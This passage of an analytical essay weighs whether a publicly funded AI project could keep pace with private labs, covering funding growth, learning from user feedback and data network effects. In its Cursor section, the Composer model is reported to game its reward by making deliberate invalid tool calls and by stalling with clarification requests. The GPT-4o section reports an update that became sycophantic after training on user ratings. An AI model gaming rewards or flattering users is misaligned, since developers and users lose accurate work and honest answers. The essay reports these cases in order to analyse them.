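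If the lab has a surplus of S in its first year and this grows at a rate r, it overtakes a flat grant of G after ln(G/S) / ln(1 + r) years. Here that is 4.7 years after the first. Doubling the grant to $60 billion delays the crossing by less than two years, to year 8. Raising the original grant by 10% a year also delays it to year 8, but through the end of year 7 it costs taxpayers about a third less than doubling the grant would. For a government that wants to keep up, raising the budget every year therefore matters more than starting with a large one.

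A company's sales cannot grow by 50% a year forever, and if growth slows early enough, the private lab may never catch up with the flat grant. At 15% a year, catching up would take almost 14 years. The public project also spends far more for the first five years, which could be enough if its purpose is to reach a particular capability by a particular date.

### What governments can afford

One argument for public funding is that governments can raise more money through taxes and borrowing than any company can. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, around a hundred times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. The share of federal spending that Apollo received at its peak would be more than $150 billion today. By this argument, only political will and continuity limit a public project.

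The Manhattan Project shows how much a project's budget can grow when it has strong political support. An early estimate put its cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. It eventually cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much over a somewhat longer period, which was a far worse overrun than the Super Collider's. In 1944, congressional leaders secretly gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project. A wartime project could be funded this way, but a peacetime AI project would probably face questions about its spending every year, and many of its supporters want it precisely because a public body would answer to legislators.

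Continuous funding is harder to secure. The Congressional Research Service compares Manhattan and Apollo with US energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and finds that in all three cases a rapid rise in funding was followed by a rapid fall. Apollo's funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Energy research lost support in the 1980s as oil became cheap again. Manhattan and Apollo had each achieved their original goals by the time they ended, so a drop in funding after that did those goals no harm.

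A government could fund an AI project with a definite end point, such as building a system that can find and repair flaws in a country's critical software, the way the United States funded the Manhattan Project and Apollo. A project meant to stay at the frontier needs spending at or near Apollo's level for as long as private labs keep growing, and neither program is a precedent for that.

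## What usage data and deployment experience add to a model

A public project with enough money for chips would still have no customers to learn from. How much it would lose depends on what developers do with usage data. They train models on some of it and use other data only to decide what to work on.

### Ratings, retries and other channels

Ratings are the simplest form of user feedback. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and OpenAI has used those clicks in training. But people rarely say when they are happy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

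Implied signals are far more common. In the same collection, 26.5% of messages were second attempts in which the user added feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Beyond the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%. In a code editor, programmers give feedback without writing a message, by keeping or deleting the suggested line.

A developer can also use whole conversations as training text, so that the model learns to write answers like the logged ones. This makes the model worse if the logged answers are poor. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the logged answers came from older and weaker models, and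 users had shown dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. If a developer's new model is better than its old one, the users' reactions are therefore more useful than the old answers.

Real tasks can also become tests. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a private test used by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. The requests in CursorBench are vaguer than those in public tests and need much more work. The typical request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests, but the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. Cursor took these tasks from its own engineers' sessions, not its customers', so a public laboratory could do the same with its own programmers, though the test would cover only the kinds of work they do.

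Developers also learn things from deployment that never enter a training set, such as which faults recur and what people want the model for. By 2025, OpenAI had noticed many more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and it made this use a larger part of its safety work.

Developers of the early chat models got their preference data largely from people they paid to compare answers, rather than from customers. In September 2025, Jin and colleagues still described post-training as relying mainly on fixed sets of expert-annotated data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain likewise report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other developers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers. So private labs built good chat models before they had worked out how to learn much from their users.

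### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor has published some of the clearest evidence that live use improves a model. Its first experiment was with Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or reject each suggestion.

Cursor trained Tab by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Jackson and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected score for showing it is

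0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to stay silent when its chance of being right is lower.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer useless ones. This improves the product, but it doesn't show that the model became better at writing code.

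Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Its software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to earn higher rewards.
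4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, in case it has become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because this kind of training works best on responses from the version of the model the developer is updating. Once the model has changed, the old responses are a less reliable guide to what it should do next. A developer that received logs once a year could still learn from them, but couldn't use them for this kind of training.

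Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding environments, which work well because computers are easy to simulate, though the person giving the instructions is much harder. Live use removes the error that comes from simulating that person, so it should help most on tasks where success depends on what a particular user meant.

Cursor measured how training on live use affected Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. With the newly trained version, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains were modest, but a developer that can repeat the cycle several times a day may not need large ones. The measures are close to what the training rewarded. They are good evidence that users were happier but weaker evidence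 that Composer could solve harder problems.

A developer can detect changes of this size without millions of users. If users originally kept 70% of edits, a relative rise of 2.28% is about 1.6 percentage points. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting that rise reliably takes around 13,000 edits per version, or somewhat more because one person's edits tend to resemble each other. A few thousand programmers in public service could produce that many in days. They would find it much harder to produce billions of tokens of fresh interactions every five hours.

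Live training also gave Composer new ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a likely penalty on a difficult task by making one. Composer learned to do this deliberately, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer's other trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop, and the number of edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor's staff noticed the trend and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real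 users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain, but catching them still depends on somebody watching the right numbers.

The Chinese technology company Tencent has reported much larger gains from a much smaller group of users. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion tool with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. Once a programmer had finished with a gap in the code, the system took the text that filled it and trained the model to suggest that text. A second model trimmed the text to a sensible length and helped filter out bad examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

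Tencent was also improving its methods for selecting data during those months, so the rise can't be attributed to more data alone. But the main experiments used only 50,000 examples, from users who together made about 2.7 million requests a day. The gain also carried over to people outside Tencent, whose acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. This suggests that a public project could learn a good deal from its own staff and a few partner agencies, at least for programming.

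The Tencent model had only 6.7 billion weights and plenty of room to improve, so the same number of corrections would probably help a frontier model less.

### A dispute over noisy feedback

Code completion data is easy to learn from because the programmer's finished code shows what the model should have written. Most conversations provide no such example. The user may complain vaguely, change the subject or leave.

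In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether such reactions can improve a model. They collected conversations in which a user was dissatisfied and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the answers, taking the user's complaint into account. They trained two small open models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests, without feedback.

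The table gives the results for one of the two models, Vicuna-7B, with conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Trained on answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Trained on answers rewritten after complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

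Feedback helped on the short questions, but on the harder ones it left the model worse than before any training. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that harder requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

Praise was even less reliable than complaints. In one of the two collections, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and thanked it when it complied. A developer that simply rewarded answers that users praised would train its model to comply with such requests.

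Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback was useful and the measurements were flawed. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had criticised an answer, and asked models to revise the answer with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

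They then asked another model to choose the better of each pair of revisions, as researchers commonly do. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It tended to choose improvements in style over corrections of substance. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated judges, so they may have missed some of the benefit of feedback.

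The figures for real conversations need some caution. The test was whether a revision did what the criticism asked, but only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read the criticism. Human judgments also agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers put a known error into a good answer and told the model only that something was wrong. This raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 60% and the large model's from 86% to 90%. Agreement with human judgments was 0.81 for this kind of data.

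However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model can correct one answer, not whether it gives better answers to the next user. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but that requires a further method.

Kleine Buening and colleagues published one in March 2026. It uses the user's next message to work out which parts of the previous answer were wrong. The model first calculates how probable each token of its answer was, given the conversation up to that point. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message in view. The training signal for each token is

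A = log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it).

Training makes the token less likely in future if A is negative and more likely if A is positive. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The extra words are less probable when the complaint is in the model's context, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The method needs no ratings and no stronger teacher model.

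Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations from a selection rich in feedback raised its scores on all five measures in the main comparison by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With a random selection, three scores still rose, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, but the score for mathematics and coding fell by 0.6. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

Other researchers have focused on choosing which feedback to learn from. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and check whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each part. If a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests a poem, the correction should change the model's normal behaviour, while the request for an analogy should affect only suitable cases. The poem is a new request, so it gives no information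 about the earlier answer.

Jin and colleagues also found that filtering was essential. Their method raised a small model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but the users in that experiment were simulated. The researchers took mathematical solutions in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps and generated complaints about those steps, which a project with no customers could also do.

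Even perfect filtering of user feedback can't recover information that the user never had. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small models that trained every night on the day's work, using simulated users' reactions to decide which attempts to learn from. In one experiment, the users could see the conversation but not whether the model had completed the task. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the user had thanked it.

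User feedback is therefore most informative about things users can check for themselves, such as whether code runs or a letter has the right tone. A user's thanks for a medical explanation or scientific analysis is much weaker evidence that it was correct. A public project aimed at science would probably lose less from having no customers than one building an everyday assistant.

The published studies may understate what a large lab can learn from usage data. They mostly used small models and public conversations, often with models that are now old, while a lab can study how millions of people react to its latest version. However, WildChat collected its conversations without selling anything, by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for the logs.

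### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

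The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also mentions the model's memory of past conversations as a possible factor.

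Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

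OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

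A developer without customers could not have made this mistake, because it would have had no user ratings to train on. It could have made a similar one with paid raters if they too preferred flattery. It would also have taken longer to find the fault, which OpenAI's tests had missed and user reports exposed within three days.

OpenAI said it would make behaviour such as sycophancy a reason to block a release, give more weight to expert testers and consider a trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. A public project could adopt all of these. Only the trial phase needs outside users, and they could be volunteers.

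### Whose data a lab may train on

A lab can have many customers and still be unable to train on what they write. Anthropic set new terms for business customers' data when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It keeps all traffic on these models, and on future ones at least as capable, for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it. It may use the data to detect attacks and to reduce the number of harmless requests that its safeguards block, but not to train new Claude models.

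OpenAI trained on at least some feedback from ChatGPT users, as its use of ratings in 2025 shows, and Cursor trains on the interactions of people who use Composer. The terms for training on user data can differ between a lab's business and consumer products, so its number of users is a poor guide to how much training data it has.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, and the customers who bring in much of the company's revenue may contribute little training data. That would weaken the feedback loop, which relies on customers to supply both revenue and data.

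Under terms of this kind, a lab can still see which products sell, read complaints, and study attacks on its safeguards. It can also give its own staff the model and train on their work. A public project could do most of this if it had users, but it could not observe what people are willing to pay for.

### Gradual release and the restricted models of 2026

Some developers treat release as a way to learn. They give a few people access to a new model, fix what goes wrong and then give more people access. One argument for this approach is that testing has limits. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtler problems.

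Developers usually find rare faults only when a model is used heavily. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a developer needs around 300,000 conversations, which 10,000 officials would produce in three days if each had ten a day. But those conversations would reveal only faults that appear in the kind of work officials do, and perhaps nothing about how the model treats a lonely teenager.

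A larger trial doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. The flattery in GPT-4o was common enough for some testers to sense it, and users in the A/B test presumably encountered it too, but it appeared in the company's figures as user satisfaction.

The main objection to learning by release is that some harm can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, but withdrawing a model doesn't reverse an attack that someone has already carried out with it. In Anthropic's tests, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Releasing a model like this to even a small random sample of the public might give it to someone dangerous.

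In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners used the model to search their own software for flaws and soon found more than 10,000 serious ones. In June, the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

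Working with these 50 well-chosen partners was enough to show Anthropic that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. The delays now came from checking flaws, reporting them and getting repairs installed, so the company began to shift its help towards those tasks. Laboratory tests would probably not have shown this, because it depends on how other organisations work.

The partners were less useful for learning how the public would use or misuse the model. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. A week later it released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that it judged robust enough. It had tested them with hired attackers and a public reward scheme that ran to over 1,000 hours. It still expected to refine the safeguards after release, because they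 blocked some harmless requests and it needed ordinary traffic to find out which.

Fable 5 passes requests on certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and most of biology, to an older model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, users were in effect working with the restricted model. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply for access. The company now learns from the general public in most fields and from vetted specialists in the dangerous ones.

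Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether a frontier model needs public users. It reached the frontier before the public had used it, so it did not need a general release to get there. But Anthropic already had years of experience with earlier Claude models and the revenue from them. A new public project would start without that revenue, and would have the experience only if it hired people who had worked on such models.

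Governments have also begun to influence which users a private lab can learn from. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company later restored it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the organisations on their restricted lists. The White House described participation as voluntary.

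If such controls spread, private labs will have fewer users for their most dangerous models, which will shrink their advantage over a public project with those models. A government could recruit 200 agencies, hospitals and utilities to test a model without selling them anything. The project could learn much of what Anthropic learned from its partners about software security, but it would need a far more varied group of users to build a good general assistant as well.

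## Whether the advantage of having users reinforces itself

A developer can benefit from its users without its lead growing over time. Suppose user feedback makes its models 5% better than those of a rival without users. If the advantage doesn't compound, the lead is still 5% after ten generations of models. If the feedback loop works and each generation adds another 5% on top of the last, the lead grows to 63%. A public project might be able to tolerate a steady gap, but a growing one would leave it with a model that few people wanted.

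### Learning from everyone or from one person

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a company learns from its customers' data. Across-user learning uses each customer's data to improve the product for all the others, as when Google Maps predicts traffic better for everyone because more drivers use it. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person using it, as when a smart thermostat learns the temperatures one household likes.

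Their model has an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price, period after period. A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. Here s is its quality apart from learning, N is the number of periods in which the company has won the market, and f is the learning curve, which rises with N and may eventually flatten. With across-user learning, the entrant wins if its advantage in s is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × (incumbent's f − entrant's f in period j).

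The sum runs over all future periods, and δ is the weight the companies give to the next period relative to the present one. Each company's f is the value it would have if that company won every period from now on. Δ is therefore a weighted average of the incumbent's learning lead over all future periods, and it can be much smaller than the incumbent's lead today.

Suppose learning can add at most 10 points to a product. The incumbent already has all 10, while the entrant starts at zero and gains 2 points in each period it wins. If δ is 0.9, Δ is 2.6. An entrant that is 2.6 points better in other respects can take the market by selling below cost until it has caught up. If both products had to be free, the entrant couldn't compensate customers with a low price. Customers would compare only today's products, so the entrant would need to be 10 points better in other respects. A public project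 that gives its model away may be in this position, because several private labs also have free versions that it cannot undercut.

Whether an entrant can catch up depends on the shape of the learning curve. It can if the curve flattens early, because the leader then has little left to learn. If the entrant's curve in the example rose for longer, to 12 points, Δ would fall to 1.6. With δ at 0.95, Δ would be slightly below zero, and the entrant would win with no data and no other advantage. An entrant with better methods and patient funders can therefore beat a leader with more data. Its chances are worse if a product improves only after a company has collected some minimum amount of data and the leader is closer to that minimum.

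In this model one company serves everybody, and whoever wins the first period wins every later one. That is too extreme for AI, where several labs have grown at the same time, but the result about the learning curve doesn't depend on one company winning every period.

Under within-user learning, the same condition for winning applies to each customer separately. Someone who has used a product for years gives up more by leaving than someone who started last week. New customers have no history with either company, so a latecomer can compete for them on equal terms.

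### A threshold for winner-takes-all

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the loop for AI companies in particular. A company's stock of useful data, D, changes at the rate

ηQ − μD,

where Q is the number of tokens it serves, η is the useful data it extracts per token, and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value as people's requests change. The stock stops growing when the two terms are equal, at ηQ/μ. A company with a constant number of users therefore doesn't build up an ever larger stock.

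This example assumes that a model's quality is proportional to its stock of user data raised to the power 0.1, and that a tenth of the stock goes out of date each month. Doubling the number of users then doubles the level at which the stock settles, but raises quality by only about 7%. Under the same assumptions, the table shows how fast a newcomer catches up with an established rival if it has as much use as the rival from its first day.

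| Months since launch | Newcomer's stock, as a share of the rival's | Newcomer's quality, as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 6 | 47% | 93% |
| 12 | 72% | 97% |
| 24 | 92% | 99% |

Data that ages quickly helps newcomers. If only 2% of the data went out of date each month, the newcomer would have 22% of its rival's stock after a year instead of 72%. Both figures assume that the newcomer gets as much use as its rival from the first day, which is generous because a newcomer usually has to win its users from somebody else.

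A project with no users has a stock of zero however long it waits, while one that opened to the public and later closed would keep 28% of its stock after a year. The power rule can't hold at zero stock, where it would give a model no quality, because a model also learns from text, paid experts and automatic checks.

Under the same assumption, 1% more users make a model 0.1% better. A lead would grow without limit only if that 0.1% improvement attracted more than another 1% of users. Zhang and Zhang assume a much weaker response: with four equal companies, a model that is 1% better gains about 1.9% more use. A company that gained 10% more users would then attract another 1.9% through the loop, then 0.4%, with the gains continuing to shrink until it had about 12% more users in total.

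Zhang and Zhang assume that data has a much larger effect on quality. They simulated four companies over 20 years, one of which began with 10% more data than the others. When the ratio η/μ was below about 1.5, that advantage faded and the four ended with equal market shares. When the ratio was higher, the leader took almost the whole market, regardless of how much its rivals spent on research.

The existence of a threshold is more believable than its value. Zhang and Zhang didn't measure η/μ for any real company. They set it at 1.2 in their main simulations because that is below the threshold, so the model can't tell us which side the industry is on. The number also depends on the units in which one counts data. Their algebra is a further problem. They write that a leader's advantage grows when

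(ηQ ÷ μD) × (response of use to quality) × (response of quality to data) > restoring force.

But at the steady stock, ηQ equals μD, so the first term is 1 and the ratio η/μ drops out. With the paper's values, the left side is then about 1.6 and the right side 0.6. That would mean a winner-takes-all outcome even in the cases where the paper's simulation produced stable rivalry.

Research spending had large effects in the same simulations, even with η/μ below the threshold. One company that raised the share of revenue it spent on research by half took nearly the whole market within five years. A leader that stopped research fell from a quarter of the market to almost nothing within three years. If the industry works like this, an interruption in funding could harm a public project at least as much as a rival's data could.

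### Evidence from web search

Search engines have relied on a loop of this kind for more than two decades. People's clicks show which results they wanted, and the search company can use that data to improve the results for the next person who types the same words. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide.

Mehta (2025), the judge in the US government's case against Google, found that Google had paid billions to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. These agreements kept rivals from collecting the queries and data they needed to compete, and discouraged others from investing in the market. In *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, the plaintiffs cite their expert's estimate that Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. These figures measure the gap in data,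 but not how much a rival would improve if the gap closed.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues tested that directly with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). They drew 5,000 queries from a week of German searches in April 2020. Cliqz answered each query repeatedly, using the same software but different shares of its past click records, from 100% down to 0.1%. Almost 600 people rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

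For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of its data, when they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which appeared about once a week in the sample, the results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of all searches, so Cliqz did worse than Google on most searches. The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its software on the smaller amounts. It also can't show whether Cliqz, which announced soon afterwards that it was closing, would have matched Google with more data.

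Microsoft's Bing is far larger than Cliqz, and more data would apparently help it much less. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal records to estimate how often people click on a result for a query Bing has not seen before, and how that rate rises as Bing gathers data. They predict that access to Google's data would raise this rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions.

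If the plaintiffs' ratio is right, adding Google's data would give Bing at least ten times as much data as it has now. A relative gain of 5.5% from ten times the data corresponds to a power of about 0.02, far below the 0.1 in the illustration above. With a power of 0.02, doubling the number of users would improve the click rate by less than 2%.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better results attract users, in an experiment with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers. They offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. For part of this group, a browser extension made Bing worse by reversing the order of its results. People noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. (The true effect could be as large as 9 points.)

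Habit and unfamiliarity had much stronger effects. When the researchers merely asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% moved to Bing. Of those who had switched for the $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing after the two weeks, and many said it was better than they had expected. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if people paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good it was. Giving Bing Google's data would hardly change its share.

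A leader can stay far ahead for years even if its user data does little to keep it there. This is only partly good news for a public project, because even a model as good as its rivals' might attract few people if they had no reason to try it.

The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible if Cliqz is still on the steep part of the learning curve and Bing is on the part where it begins to flatten. A public project with a few thousand users would be closer to Cliqz, and could expect to improve a lot as it gained its first million users. But language models should depend less than search engines on records of rare requests. A search engine needs clicks on the same or similar queries, while a model can often use what it learned in pre-training to answer a question that nobody has asked before.

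A third experiment examined a smaller company's use of the market leader's data. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) worked with a Chinese technology company whose app completes search queries as people type. Some of its suggestions came from the market leader's system. For 108 days, the company withheld those suggestions from a random part of a group of 2.3 million users.

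Without the leader's suggestions, people clicked 4.6% less often on average, but the drop shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% by the end. Clicks recovered most for queries on which the company had accumulated more searches of its own, which suggests that relying on the leader had slowed its learning. A public project that built its service on another developer's model might likewise have a better product at first but get less practice at improving its own.

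The prospect of a feedback loop may also deter rivals before they have a product. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a leader with more data can copy any rival's improvement for less than the rival spent on it. Investors foresee this and refuse to fund the rival, and the leader then has little reason to innovate either. A public project is less vulnerable to this because its funders don't need to expect a profit.

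### Turnover among language models

The leading language models were not hard to displace in 2025, as they should have been if user data gave a large and growing advantage. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how developers and companies used models through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. The most used model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months, and none of the top ten in December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

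This is good evidence against a winner-takes-all market, at least up to the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that a developer can do without users. The companies that took turns at the top all had customers and a great deal of money, and they belonged to a small group that nobody new was joining. The number of developers with closed models, which only they and their partners can run, stayed at ten from April to December, while dozens of new developers released open models that anyone can download. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because many are young software companies and they chose a service designed to make switching easy.

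Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that switching model suppliers is easy for business customers in general. A company that uses a model through a programming interface sends text and gets text back, so it can change supplier by altering a setting. Unlike someone leaving a social network, it doesn't have to persuade others to move too.

Most companies seem to make little use of this freedom. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Microsoft's business customers using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those customers still gave more than 90% of their use to a single model. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mainly replaced use of older versions. Customers' ability to leave still limits what a lab can charge, even if few of them do.

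Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a widely used Chinese open model that costs $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. They argue that cheap open models limit what the leading labs can charge, which would weaken the part of the loop that depends on revenue. Demirer and colleagues likewise found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores. Yet closed models still accounted for about 75% of use on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the tests don't measure something customers value, or customers distrust open models for other reasons, such as privacy or poor support. In either case, the limit has been high enough for Anthropic's revenue to more than double between the first and second quarters of 2026.

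Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that learning from users helped Google beat Microsoft in search, but give two reasons why it may not work the same way for AI. The first is that the most useful business data is stored on the customer's servers, and contracts usually forbid the lab to train on it. Anthropic's terms for its newest models do rule out training on business traffic. A machine tool manufacturer, for instance, can use a model to analyse its designs without the lab learning anything about them.

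Their second reason is that gaps in scale are smaller in AI than in search. Google already had far more search data than Microsoft by 2008, while they see a much narrower gap between the leading AI labs and the developers of open models. This is the weaker objection. Their evidence is a chart comparing the models' capabilities, which doesn't measure how much data each developer has. One of the people behind the Centre for Future Generations' proposal for a European institution also replied in a comment on the essay that Chinese open models are falling further behind in independent tests. And since these developers all have users, a small gap between them is weak evidence that a project without users could keep up.

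### Coding tools and stored history

Programming may be an exception to the first objection, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede. The maker of a coding tool such as Cursor receives the useful data as part of the service. This would be a large exception, since programming accounted for nearly half of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025.

Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Anthropic's models for most of 2025, moving to each new version as it came out. But in late August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which took a large share from both Anthropic and Google. A feedback loop strong enough to shut out newcomers should have prevented that, though the loop may still have helped Anthropic improve its models faster than it otherwise would have.

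Personal assistants could be harder for users to leave. An assistant that remembers someone's projects, preferences and past mistakes becomes more useful to that person over time, which is called within-user learning. A rival with an equally good model may still seem worse for the first few months because it has no information about its new user.

Hagiu and Wright show that the effect is stronger when an assistant also learns from its other users. People who expect to stay with a product want the one that will improve most, which is the one they expect others to choose. The leader can then keep its users partly because everyone expects it to, even if all the products are free and anyone may leave. A public assistant would be at a disadvantage if people thought it might lose its funding, since few would then spend a year teaching it about their work. Letting people take their stored history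 from one assistant to another would remove much of the difficulty of switching, though a new assistant would still have to learn what its rivals had already learned from their other users.

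## Developers near the frontier with little revenue or few users

OpenAI built GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day, before it had a product to sell. Several other developers have worked at or near the frontier with little revenue or few users, and each is a rough test of the argument that a public project would be held back by a lack of revenue and user feedback. Meta and xAI are also useful comparisons because they had money and a huge audience but still had trouble keeping up.

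### DeepMind and OpenAI before their products

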